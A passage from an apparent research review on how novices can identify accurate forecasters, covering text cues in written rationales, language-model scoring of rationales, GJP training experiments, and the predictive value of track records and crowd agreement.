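They also scored how forecasters handled conflicting considerations in their rationales. Their software rates a text's "integrative complexity" from 1, for simple right-or-wrong reasoning, to 7, for explicit trade-offs between several perspectives. In one rationale on the missile question, a forecaster argued that North Korea had tested shorter-range missiles in May, feared nobody and would probably test again. That rationale scored 1.5. In another, a forecaster argued that North Korea might feel forgotten and return to its 2017 tactics, but that too much attention could get it into trouble with China. That rationale scored 4 and was also much longer.

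The software scores two kinds of complexity separately. Dialectical complexity is how much a text weighs opposing considerations, using words like "however". Elaborative complexity is how much it gives multiple reasons for the same conclusion, using words like "moreover". Karvetski and colleagues predicted that only dialectical complexity would correlate with accuracy, because people who give many reasons for one conclusion tend to be more confident, and political forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident.

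### Sorting forecasters by their words

In an earlier study, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) looked for differences between more and less accurate forecasters without starting from a theory of good reasoning. From Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, they kept 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people who had written reasons for at least five forecasts. They left out rationales that were mostly quotations, then compared the 500 people with the best standardized Brier scores to the 500 with the worst.

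The top 500 wrote longer rationales, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47. They used more numbers and less emotional language, quoted outside sources more often, and expressed uncertainty in more of their sentences. They also wrote more about the past and less about the present and future.

Zong and colleagues next trained several programs to tell the two groups apart by their words, and the programs were right about 70% of the time. When the groups grew to the top and bottom 1,000, which covers nearly everyone, the programs were right about 65% of the time. Under the normal model used earlier, the chance of sorting someone into the correct half equals the chance of picking the better of two random people. So 65% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, as strong as the link between step size and accuracy in GJP.

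That figure may overstate how well the programs can identify accurate forecasters from their written reasons. The phrases that counted most in a forecaster's favor included "it seems unlikely", "there is no" and "they won't", while "there will be" counted against them. Zong and colleagues interpret several of the favorable phrases as signs of uncertainty, but many of them just say that something won't happen. Most dramatic events in short-term questions don't happen, so the programs may partly have learned to recognize who was predicting "no". Zong and colleagues also split their data by forecaster and not by question, so a program could have learned which answers were right on particular questions.

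In a harder test, the programs used only the first rationale that each new forecaster had written. Of the 100 people they ranked highest, between 64 and 67 were in the more accurate half. When people were ranked by the Brier score of that first forecast instead, 62 of the top 100 were. One rationale was therefore about as informative as one scored forecast. Neither is very informative, but a rationale can be assessed before the outcome is known.

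Zong and colleagues also studied 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings. This time they compared each analyst's more accurate forecasts with the same analyst's less accurate ones, and tested the programs on new companies in a later year. The programs' accuracy ranged from 55 to 71%, depending on the method and on how extreme the compared forecasts were.

This time, the accurate notes contained less uncertain language rather than more. Zong and colleagues suggest that good forecasters express more doubt than other people, but that any given person is more often right when she feels sure. Among the 19 analysts, those who hedged more had smaller average errors (correlation −0.24), but the sample is too small to rule out chance. If this explanation is right, a novice should trust an expert who generally hedges more than her colleagues, and trust her most when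 she hedges less than usual.

### Comparison classes and "however"

Karvetski and colleagues tested their predictions on two datasets. The first contained 27,507 rationales by 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament. The workers could read each other's forecasts and reasons, and the researchers measured accuracy by comparing each forecast with the consensus on the same day. The second contained 69,263 rationales from GJP, grouped into 1,948 forecaster-years, each covering one person in one season. In both, the researchers used only each person's first rationale on each question and averaged the scores for each person.

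No software existed for detecting comparison classes, so the researchers trained their own. For each of 100 questions, they chose one rationale that used a comparison class and one that didn't. This pairing kept the program from treating "gold" or "price" as evidence of a comparison class merely because forecasters often use comparison classes to predict commodity prices.

The program was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. It learned from how often common words appeared in each text, and "year", "last", "average" and "below" were among the most useful. For any new rationale, it estimates the probability that the text contains a comparison class.

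To check the program, one of the researchers graded more than 300 other rationales from 0 to 3 without seeing the program's answers. The grades and the program's probabilities correlated at 0.52, so the program only partly matches a human reader's judgment. It would probably give a high score to a forecaster who wrote "last year was worse than average", even if the forecaster hadn't counted any cases.

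The table compares the results with those from Good Judgment Open. Positive numbers mean that people who used the cue more were more accurate. Where the researchers describe only the direction of a link, the table shows only the direction.

| Cue | Good Judgment Open | Paid workers, 2019 | GJP volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | – | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | – | 0.20 | 0.28 |
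| Integrative complexity | – | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words | positive | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Focus on the past | positive | 0.13 | positive |
| Focus on the future | negative | −0.09 | negative |
| First-person pronouns | positive | no clear link | positive |
| Quotations | positive | no clear link | positive |

Of two paid workers, the one who scored higher on comparison classes or dialectical complexity would be the more accurate forecaster about 56% of the time. Among GJP's volunteers, the figure is 60% for comparison classes and 59% for dialectical complexity.

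Some cues predicted accuracy in one group but not the other. Tentative words such as "perhaps" and "it seems" predicted accuracy among the paid workers but not in GJP, where training made people less tentative and more accurate. A novice who judges forecasters by such words is therefore relying on a cue that depends on the setting. First-person pronouns and quotations predicted accuracy only in GJP. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that quoting a source helps less when everyone can read everyone else's reasons, because the information spreads quickly.

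Forecasters' own reports of how they reasoned also predicted accuracy poorly. In GJP's last season, forecasters could tick a box to say they had considered a comparison class. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's score in the same season. The two measures correlated at 0.29. An expert's claim to start from base rates is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the use of base rates in the expert's written reasons.

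### Length, effort and teamwork

More accurate forecasters also tended to write more. Among the paid workers, average word count correlated with accuracy at 0.12, and with comparison classes and every measure of complexity at more than 0.70. A longer text is more likely to contain phrases like "last year" and "however", so these cues might predict accuracy only because they measure length.

The published figures allow a rough check. If dialectical complexity correlates at exactly 0.70 with length, its correlation with accuracy among people who write equally long rationales is

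(0.20 − 0.12 × 0.70) ÷ √((1 − 0.12²)(1 − 0.70²)) = 0.16

The same calculation gives 0.14 for comparison classes, but only 0.04 for elaborative complexity, down from a simple correlation of 0.11. So when length is equal, words like "however" keep most of their correlation with accuracy, while words like "moreover" lose most of theirs, as Karvetski and colleagues had predicted.

Effort could still explain what remains. Someone who spends an hour on a question will probably find more precedents and objections, and forecast better, than someone who spends five minutes. A novice can still use precedents and objections as a cue to accuracy, as long as the effort went into the forecast. The cue becomes misleading when the writer puts the effort into persuading readers.

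Teamwork is a bigger problem for the GJP figures. In the last season, untrained volunteers working alone wrote 28 words per rationale on average and scored 0.07 standard deviations below the mean. Superforecasters, who worked in teams, wrote 83 words and scored 0.39 above it. Team members had to justify their forecasts to each other, which encourages fuller reasons, and they could share information. The correlations of 0.32 and 0.28 therefore partly reflect working conditions, not only differences between people. The paid workers had no teams, and their correlations were lower. Volunteers whom GJP judged on their reasoning also wrote more, by about 21 words, but were hardly more accurate.

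Karvetski and colleagues also tried to tell from a single rationale which group of forecasters its writer belonged to. Given one rationale by a superforecaster and one by an ordinary trained team member, their statistical model would correctly identify the superforecaster's 64% of the time. Even that figure is optimistic, because they tested the model on the same texts they had trained it on.

The researchers warn that all their evidence comes from tournaments that rewarded accuracy alone. They had not tested the cues on ideological debates, media commentary or intelligence reports, where writers often mix analysis with advocacy. Much public writing about AI catastrophe also mixes the two. An advocate can introduce an objection with "however" only to dismiss it, and can choose the comparison class that supports her side.

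### Language models as readers

Counting words can't show whether an argument makes sense, so in 2026 Karvetski and a largely different team had OpenAI's GPT-4o read 55,463 GJP rationales, each with its question and the forecaster's probability. GPT-4o scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, such as statistical reasoning, oversimplification and extreme confidence. A regression then combined these 60 scores into one, using the weights that best predicted accuracy in a separate part of the data.

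Across 1,770 forecaster-years, the combined score correlated with accuracy at 0.51, and the older word-based methods at 0.39. A novice who chose the higher-scoring of two forecasters would pick the more accurate one 67% of the time using the combined score and 63% using the older methods. For a single forecast, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.06. A novice who has read one article by an expert is closer to the single-forecast case.

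The most heavily weighted pattern was whether a forecaster's probability matched their written reasons. Someone who calls an event nearly impossible and then gives it a 30% chance scores badly on this. Oversimplifying and ignoring precedent also lowered a forecaster's score. Once the score included these other patterns, signs of open-mindedness and statistical reasoning had almost no weight, and dialectical reasoning had none. These three may still be useful on their own, since the patterns overlap.

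The individual weights are hard to interpret. For example, "extreme confidence" counted against a forecast, while describing an outcome as inevitable or impossible counted in its favor, even though the two patterns are nearly the same.

GPT-4o's training data might also have included the outcomes of GJP's questions, which closed years before its training ended, so the model could have given higher scores to reasons that led to the right answer. Karvetski and colleagues checked this with 24 questions that resolved in summer 2025, well after the training data ended. With the weights from GJP, the scores correlated with accuracy at 0.46 across 2,221 new forecasters and at 0.16 for single forecasts. Exposure to the outcomes can therefore explain little of the original result.

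The scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than at finding the best. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the GJP forecasters into nine equal groups by these scores. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.08 from the third highest to the highest. In the 2025 data, the top three groups barely differed. It is therefore fair to discount a forecaster who gives poor reasons, but written reasons help little in choosing between two people who both argue well.

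Human readers face another difficulty because they tend to favor longer rationales. In GJP's last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 rationales by others. Their average ratings correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts, while the language model's scores correlated at 0.23. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, which had practically no link with accuracy in these data. Raters also barely penalized extreme confidence, the pattern most strongly associated with poor forecasts after controlling for the others.

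The comparison was unfair to the raters because they did not see the probabilities, so they couldn't judge whether these matched the reasons. In the 2025 data, human ratings of helpfulness did slightly better than the model on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse on forecasters (0.33 against 0.46). All these figures use the average of at least three raters. When two GJP raters scored the same rationales, their scores correlated at only 0.33, so one novice's impression would be less reliable than the averages.

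### Language models as writers

Anyone can now also have a language model write a balanced paragraph of reasons, with base rates and objections, in seconds. Writing one used to require skill or effort, and research on job applications suggests how such a cue changes when it no longer does.

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that workers' written proposals on one online job platform were a sign of effort and ability before language models spread. Proposals averaged 5.16 on one measure before then, while those later written with the platform's AI tool averaged 11.88. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that workers who already tailored their cover letters well gained less from AI, so the differences between workers narrowed. Employers responded by giving less weight to the letters and more to workers' reputations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports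 that college admissions essays also improved sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and that changes in the quality of applicants don't seem to explain the improvement.

Readers can't easily correct for this. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people with expertise in machine learning could not reliably tell whether a human or a language model had written a research summary, although they were confident they could. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), AI evaluators preferred applications written by certain models regardless of the candidate's quality. A language model that scores rationales might likewise reward the style of the model that wrote them.

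None of these studies involved forecasts, and how much the model weakens the cue depends on how a forecaster uses it. A forecaster who asks for precedents and objections before settling on a number may end up with a better number, and the text still explains it. But if the forecaster has already decided on 10% and then asks for a thoughtful defense, the model could produce the same text, with comparison classes and "howevers" that had no influence on the forecast.

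The scores predicted accuracy in the 2025 data even though language models were already widely available when the forecasters wrote their rationales. But those forecasters had less reason to polish their writing than an expert seeking public trust. However polished the text is, a novice can still check whether the past cases it cites are real and whether the probability follows from them. If an expert has been writing for many years, her texts from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are better evidence of how she reasons on her own.

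## Do these habits cause accuracy or only accompany it?

A marker doesn't have to cause accuracy to be useful. If people who give better written reasons are usually more accurate, a novice benefits from picking them. But the explanation matters when she judges people outside the tournament. Suppose GJP's frequent revisers did well only because they were interested in world politics, which led them to read more and also to log in more. A columnist with a weekly deadline might revise just as often because of the deadline, so frequent revision would no longer indicate accuracy. If revising itself improves forecasts, it should help the columnist too.

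The difference also matters when experts know which habits novices look for, because an expert may take up a habit only to impress them. Doing so will still improve her forecasts if the habit causes accuracy, but if the habit merely accompanies accuracy, she will only seem more accurate.

To test whether these habits cause accuracy, researchers have to change something about randomly chosen people and see whether their accuracy changes. GJP did this by varying training, teamwork and the standards it used to judge its volunteers.

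### The training experiments

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report on the tournament's first two seasons. In the first, they randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to one of two courses, each about 45 minutes long. The probability course taught people to start from comparison classes, average estimates from several sources, extrapolate trends and watch for overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures and warned against probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made in his scenario exercise.

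Both courses improved accuracy, and GJP combined them in the second season. By the third season, the combined course taught ten principles. Six were about forecasting in general, such as revising forecasts when the evidence changes and reviewing past ones. The other four were about politics, such as knowing who holds power and what they want.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared trained and untrained volunteers who worked alone, with 97 to 205 people in each group. The table shows their average Brier scores. For the first season, the trained scores are from the probability course. The last column is calculated from the published standardized scores and assumes they follow a bell curve.

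| Season | Untrained | Trained | Improvement | Chance that a trained volunteer is more accurate than an untrained one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 63% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 66% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 59% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 58% |

Atanasov and colleagues estimate that training typically improves accuracy by roughly 8 to 10% a season, which is a lot for less than an hour's work. Extra effort afterwards doesn't seem to explain the gain. In the last season, trained volunteers spent 3.7 hours a week forecasting and untrained ones spent 4.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

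The comparison leaves out people who forecast on 30 questions or fewer. This is a weakness because training could affect who stays active, making the remaining groups different despite random assignment. Trained volunteers did attempt fewer questions in the first season. But the 2014 analysis covered nearly everyone in that season and still found a benefit from training, so the cutoff can't fully explain the benefit.

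Returning volunteers also kept their earlier assignment, so the later seasons mixed newcomers with people who had chosen to come back. Among newcomers alone, the gains were 10%, 3% and 7% in the second, third and fourth seasons. All three were positive, but none was statistically significant by itself.

The experiments tested the course as a whole, so they can't show which principle helped. In the fourth season, trained volunteers could tick a box for each of the ten principles they used in a forecast. Forecasts with the comparison-class box ticked had an average score of 0.17, where lower is better, compared with 0.37 for forecasts with no box ticked. Forecasts that drew on "other perspectives", the principle closest to open-mindedness, averaged 0.63. But forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so these differences may partly reflect how hard the questions were. Some questions have obvious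 comparison classes, and people may look for other perspectives mainly when a question is hard.

Starting from past frequencies can also lead to bad scores when something unusual happens. In September 2011, GJP asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the share of past four-month periods with such an event, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. This result doesn't show that the training was wrong, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

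### How much of the gain comes from smaller revisions?

Atanasov and colleagues found that trained volunteers revised their forecasts in steps 12% smaller than those of untrained volunteers. They estimated that smaller revisions accounted for 29% of training's effect on accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%.

This is a mediation estimate, like the one in Haran and colleagues' study of open-mindedness, and it is the product of two numbers. Training reduced the size of revisions by 0.22 standard deviations. Among people with the same training, those whose revisions were one standard deviation smaller had standardized Brier scores that were 0.13 better on average. The product, 0.22 × 0.13 = 0.029, is 29% of the total training effect of 0.098.

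The first link is experimental because volunteers were randomly assigned to take the course, but the second is a correlation because nobody assigned them to revise in small or large steps. The estimate is correct only if, among equally trained people, those who revise in small steps don't differ from those who revise in large steps in anything else that affects accuracy. But those who revise in small steps also score higher on intelligence tests and make better first forecasts.

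If the course improved only people's first estimates, people would need smaller revisions and would also score better. The calculation would then attribute part of the gain to the smaller revisions, even though the revisions contributed nothing.

The timing of the gains gives this explanation some support. In both of the first two seasons, the probability course improved the Brier scores of people working alone by 0.04 in a question's first week and by 0.02 in its last. But in the second season, trained teams did slightly worse in the first week than untrained teams. In the earlier simulation, shrinking people's revisions made their scores worse. The 29% is therefore a poor guide to what forecasters would gain by deliberately taking smaller steps, and Atanasov and colleagues warn against giving that advice.

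The evidence that training works by making people revise more often is weaker. Trained volunteers revised about 15% more often, and Atanasov and colleagues attribute 17% of the training effect to this, but the interval runs from −2% to 35%. In Chang and colleagues' analysis, more frequent forecasts explained part of the training effect in the first and third seasons but not in the second and fourth. The 17% also can't be added to the share attributed to the other habit, because each estimate comes from a model that leaves out the other habit.

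### Judging people on their reasons

In the fourth season, GJP tested whether people forecast better when they know someone will judge their reasoning. The ten-month experiment randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers to groups. GJP judged some on how well their written reasons followed the course's guidelines, some on accuracy and some on both. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) conclude that judging people on accuracy has long-term benefits.

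Karvetski and colleagues later used regressions to estimate what each of GJP's interventions added. People wrote 21 more words when GJP judged their reasons, with a gain of only 0.04 standard deviations in accuracy. Training added 16 words and 0.09 standard deviations, and teamwork added 9 words and 0.18. If forecasters otherwise vary as much as the volunteers in the training experiments did, a novice who knew only which of two people had been judged on her reasons, and picked her, would choose the more accurate forecaster about 55% of the time. The figure would be 60% for training and 69% for teamwork.

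The group averages give even less support for judging reasons. The table covers trained volunteers in the fourth season, and higher scores mean greater accuracy.

| What GJP judged | Words, alone | Accuracy, alone | Words, in teams | Accuracy, in teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not the reasons | 46 | 0.01 | 54 | 0.21 |
| Reasons and accuracy | 58 | 0.09 | 68 | 0.22 |
| Reasons only | 62 | 0.00 | 73 | 0.18 |

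People judged only on their reasons wrote the longest explanations but were no more accurate than people who had only taken the course. Even at equal length, their rationales scored slightly higher on comparison classes, by about as much as training raised that score. They had all taken the course too, so they may have had little left to gain. But the experiment suggests that people who know their reasoning is being judged can improve a marker without improving their forecasts, and novices have to worry that public experts do the same.

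Other experiments suggest that the effect of accountability depends on the task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that people made better judgments when held accountable for their process rather than their results in simple tasks, but not in complex ones. Forecasting AI catastrophe is probably both highly unpredictable and politically charged, and *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, reports that accountability generally didn't help on tasks with either feature and sometimes made performance worse.

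### Intelligence, effort and self-selection

Intelligence could produce some of the correlations by making people both more accurate and more likely to have good habits. It doesn't seem to explain the link between small revisions and accuracy. When Atanasov and colleagues added intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness to their regression, the coefficient for step size rose from 0.098 to 0.105, while the coefficient for update frequency fell from 0.079 to 0.060. These changes are only approximate because the regression with the added variables used a smaller sample. Intelligence tests also miss some of what makes people good at forecasting.

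In Chang and colleagues' study of training, a combined measure of cognitive ability predicted accuracy in all four seasons, while actively open-minded thinking (AOT) was not a significant predictor in any. Training helped people with higher and lower cognitive ability by similar amounts, except in the first season, when the scenario course helped those with higher ability less than those with lower ability. Atanasov and colleagues estimated that an hour of training improved accuracy about as much as an extra 1.5 standard deviations of fluid intelligence.

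Effort explains frequent revisions better than it explains small ones. Volunteers' activity on the website predicted most of the variation in how often they revised. But among people who revised equally often, those who logged in more per question made larger revisions, and news clicks made no difference. GJP could only measure activity on its own website, however, so someone who read newspapers for an hour before logging in would look no busier than someone who guessed.

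Mellers and colleagues (2015) report that the best forecasters considered forecasting a skill that takes practice and constant attention to the news. Their effort also seems to depend on the setting. In the second season, superforecasters placed in elite teams made 7.8 predictions per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Because GJP put all the top performers in elite teams, nobody knows how hard they would have worked elsewhere. An expert may rarely revise a public forecast simply because she has no leaderboard or teammates to motivate her.

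Self-selection limits even the randomized experiments. GJP's volunteers had signed up for a forecasting contest and completed about two hours of tests. In the first two seasons, 83% were men and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate education. The experiments therefore show how training affected people who wanted to forecast well. An expert with a position to defend might use the same course to find comparison classes that support that position.

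Self-selection can also hide a real link. Suppose people stay in an unpaid contest if they are either very talented or very keen. Among those who stay, the less talented will tend to be keener, so effort will look less useful than it is. This is one reason a correlation can differ between volunteers and experts.

### Bias, information and noise

Training can improve forecasts in several ways, and a better Brier score doesn't show which. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues developed a statistical model, *Bias, Information, Noise*, to separate them. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. Information is how well forecasts distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. Noise is scatter unrelated to the outcome, as when a forecast depends on which article someone read last.

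Take a set of questions where half the events have a 10% chance of happening and the other half have a 50% chance.

| Forecaster | What she says | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% and 50% | 0.34 |
| Biased | 20% and 60% | 0.36 |
| Noisy | 10 points too high or too low, at random | 0.36 |
| Uninformed | 30% on everything | 0.42 |

The biased and the noisy forecasters get the same score but need different remedies. Averaging many noisy forecasts removes most of the noise if their errors are independent, but it doesn't remove a bias they share.

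Karvetski and colleagues say the model traces how methods of improving forecasts extract more information, reduce bias and reduce noise. The 2014 experiments fit this description, because training improved both calibration and discrimination. Volunteers were overconfident on average, especially those without training. Better discrimination means that training did more than make people cautious. But these results can't separate bias from noise, because random scatter pushes some forecasts too close to 0% or 100%, which looks like overconfidence.

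Less noise would also make revisions smaller. A forecaster who stops reacting to unimportant news changes her forecasts less and scores better, even if she knows nothing new. Her small revisions would then be a sign of low noise. Shrinking all revisions equally would also weaken her response to important news, which may be why the simulated forecasts got worse.

### Which habits have experimental support?

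Gathering information has the most direct support, because Haran and colleagues randomly varied it and found that it helped up to a point. GJP's experiments also support taking other people's views into account. In the first season, volunteers who could see the spread of other people's forecasts were more accurate than those who worked alone, and members of teams that could discuss the questions did better still. Discussion also gave people news and encouragement, so the benefit may not have come from weighing opposing arguments.

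Indirect evidence suggests that using comparison classes and averaging several estimates both improve accuracy. They were part of a course that improved accuracy, but GJP never tested either one alone.

The evidence for the other habits is still correlational. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to revise more often or in smaller steps, think more like foxes, become more open-minded or write "however" more often. Teams wrote more dialectically complex rationales and forecast more accurately, but working in a team could have caused both.

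## Are thinking habits a better guide than a track record?

A novice who knew a forecaster's past scores might not need to look at how the forecaster thinks. But past scores only help if people who do well on one set of questions also do well on the next.

Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each GJP volunteer's questions from the same period into two halves and found a strong correlation (0.75) between accuracy on one half and accuracy on the other. At that correlation, a novice who chose between two volunteers by their accuracy on one half would have a 77% chance of picking the one who was more accurate on the other.

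The link was weaker from one year to the next. AI Impacts gives a correlation of 0.65, citing Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. Atanasov and Himmelstein report lower correlations for leaderboard ranks, 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. A correlation of 0.65 would give the novice a 73% chance of picking the better forecaster for the coming year, and the lower correlations would give a 62 to 65% chance. The leaderboard gave people average scores on questions they skipped, so a volunteer's rank also depended on how many questions he answered, which could change from year to year.

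Traders' ranks in GJP's prediction markets, where volunteers bet on outcomes and the highest earners won, were even less stable, with correlations between seasons of 0.25 and 0.18. A year of successful betting is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a year of good Brier scores.

AI Impacts also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If two years' scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.65, that correlation alone would keep only about 27% of the top 2% in the top 2%. But GJP put its superforecasters into teams with each other, and they worked harder than other volunteers, so the 70% partly reflects conditions that an expert with one famous success may not have.

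People's accuracy is consistent partly because they put in a consistent amount of effort. The accuracy of their last forecasts on a question was more stable across the two halves (0.83) than that of their first forecasts (0.68), probably because some people always keep their forecasts up to date and others never do.

### Five kinds of predictor

Atanasov and Himmelstein compare past accuracy with other ways of finding good forecasters. They sort the measures into five kinds: past accuracy, agreement with the crowd, behavior (such as revising often), disposition (such as intelligence and open-mindedness) and expertise. They first collected 89 correlations from 16 papers. Because those papers used different people, questions and scores, Atanasov and Himmelstein then calculated as many of the measures as they could for the same 515 GJP volunteers.

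A positive number in the table means that people who were higher on the measure were more accurate. Most figures for past accuracy, crowd agreement and behavior relate the measure on one set of questions to accuracy on a different set.

| Kind | Measure | Published studies | 515 GJP volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Accuracy on other questions | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with the crowd | Closeness to the consensus, all forecasts | 0.44 | 0.60 |
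| | Closeness to the consensus, first forecasts only | – | 0.52 |
| Behavior | Smaller revisions | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| | More frequent revisions | 0.32 to 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Bolder first forecasts | – | 0.15 |
| | Answering more questions | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| Disposition | Tests of fluid intelligence | 0.09 to 0.34 | 0.27 |
| | AOT | 0.00 to 0.15 | 0.10 |
| | Conscientiousness | – | −0.13 |
| Expertise | Political knowledge | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 |
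| | Rating oneself an expert | – | 0.00 |

Past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy, and what people say about themselves is among the worst. Volunteers rated their own expertise very consistently (a correlation of 0.97 between the two halves), but those who called themselves experts were no more accurate than anyone else. A novice should therefore ignore an expert's confidence in her own expertise.

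Atanasov informally polled 30 Twitter users on which of four measures correlates most closely with forecasting accuracy. 40% chose open-mindedness, and fewer than 20% chose the right answer, the size of a forecaster's revisions.

### Agreement with the crowd

The best predictor of accuracy that doesn't require known answers is how close a forecaster's probabilities are to the crowd's. Witkowski and colleagues' proxy score replaces the outcome in the Brier score with the crowd's probability. If the forecaster says p and the crowd says c, the score on a yes/no question is 2(p − c)², and lower is better. If the crowd says 30%, a forecaster who says 40% scores 0.02 and one who says 70% scores 0.32.

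This works if the crowd is right about the probability. An event with a true probability of c gives a forecaster who says p an expected Brier score of

2(p − c)² + 2c(1 − c)

The second term is the same for everyone, so forecasters differ only in the first term, the proxy score. For this to work in practice, the crowd only has to be more accurate than most of its members, which it usually is. In GJP, of two forecasters, the one with the better proxy score on 30 questions was also more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

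The method fails when the crowd is wrong. If the true probability in the example is 70%, the forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.42 and the one who says 40% has 0.60, but the one who says 40% still gets the better proxy score. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho tested the method on 11 questions about politics, economics and health and found it slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones. They also warn that it may miss accurate people with unusual views.

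A novice has to judge unusual views on AI catastrophe. She would also have to choose which crowd to compare experts with, since an expert who is close to the median AI researcher may be far from the median superforecaster. Experts can also copy a published median, whereas the GJP volunteers in this analysis couldn't see each other's forecasts.

Atanasov and Himmelstein nevertheless expect agreement with the crowd to be the most useful measure in a hypothetical public tournament on existential risk, where some questions might run for a hundred years. They expect behavior to be the next most useful and past accuracy to add little at first. They didn't test these predictions.

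They also combined the measures in a regression that drops any predictor that adds too little. When they left out past scores, closeness to the consensus got the most weight and the boldness of first forecasts the second most. How often people revised got less weight. The regression dropped open-mindedness, political knowledge, education and self-rated expertise. The best volunteers therefore tended to make first forecasts that were close to the crowd's but somewhat bolder. Boldness may have helped because the crowd's forecast was too cautious.

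Step size had very different weights in the regression's two runs (0.004 and 0.040). It is strongly correlated with closeness to the consensus (0.66), probably because both reflect good first estimates.

### How quickly past scores become useful

At the start of a tournament nobody has scores, so organizers must rely on tests and questionnaires. Himmelstein and colleagues studied how soon past performance becomes more useful than these. In the 2018 season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, they calculated each volunteer's record after every 10 resolved questions, up to 80. Each time, they used the record, the test results and demographic details to predict accuracy on the remaining 108 questions.

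Past performance became the stronger predictor once 20 questions had resolved, and its predictive value kept growing up to 80 questions. But this measure of performance included how many forecasts people had made as well as how accurate they were. Until 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did, so early in a record, a habit can be more informative than the scores.

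This didn't happen in 2019, when past accuracy was the best measure of performance from the first check, at 20 questions. The paid workers that season had to make at least five forecasts in every weekly session, so they differed less in effort. The number of forecasts is probably a useful marker only where people can choose how much to do.

How researchers calculate the record also matters. After 80 questions in 2018, the full model explained 34% of the differences between forecasters with simple standardized scores and 57% with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that separate strong from weak forecasters. Himmelstein and colleagues' version also adjusted for when people made their forecasts, since forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches.

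In a stricter test, they built the models on earlier questions and compared the predictions with people's accuracy on later questions. The table shows the correlations, with track records scored using item response theory.

| Information used | 2018 volunteers | 2019 paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and questionnaires | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Using past performance raised the novice's chance of picking the better forecaster from 57% to 63% among the volunteers and 69% among the paid workers. Adding the tests did not raise it further. The track records covered the first 60 questions to resolve in 2018 and the first 150 in 2019, although most people answered only some of them.

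### What the habits add to a record

Atanasov and colleagues made a similar comparison for revision habits by adding past accuracy to the regression that predicted GJP volunteers' scores from how they revised their forecasts. Each coefficient shows how much the predicted standardized Brier score changes when a measure rises by one standard deviation. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative coefficient means that people with higher values on that measure tended to be more accurate. Past accuracy is also a Brier score, so its positive coefficient means that people with worse past scores tended to do worse later.

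| Measure | Without past accuracy | With past accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of revisions | −0.079 | −0.037 |
| Size of revisions | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Past accuracy | – | 0.173 |

Once the regression includes past accuracy, the coefficient for how often forecasters revise falls by about half, and the coefficient for the size of their revisions falls by three-quarters. Both coefficients remain statistically distinguishable from zero, but the habits add little in practice. Past accuracy has a correlation of 0.75 with later accuracy, so it alone accounts for about 56% of the variation. Adding revision habits and training raises that to 57%. A novice who had records this long for the forecasters would choose almost equally well if she ignored their habits.

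### How long must a record be?

The halves in this study averaged about 56 questions, far more than a novice will find for most public experts. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, estimates how reliable a shorter record would be. If a record has reliability R (its correlation with another record of the same length), one that is m times as long has reliability

mR ÷ (1 + (m − 1)R)

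For five questions, m is 5/56, or 0.089, and the reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.21. For ten questions it is 0.35.

These figures understate how well a short record predicts accuracy, because they compare it with another record that is equally short and equally affected by luck. The novice wants to predict how someone will do over many questions. The correlation between a short and a long record is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so accuracy on ten questions correlates with accuracy on 56 others at √(0.35 × 0.75) = 0.51.

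| Scored questions | Reliability | Correlation with accuracy on 56 others | Chance of picking the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 67% |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 74% |
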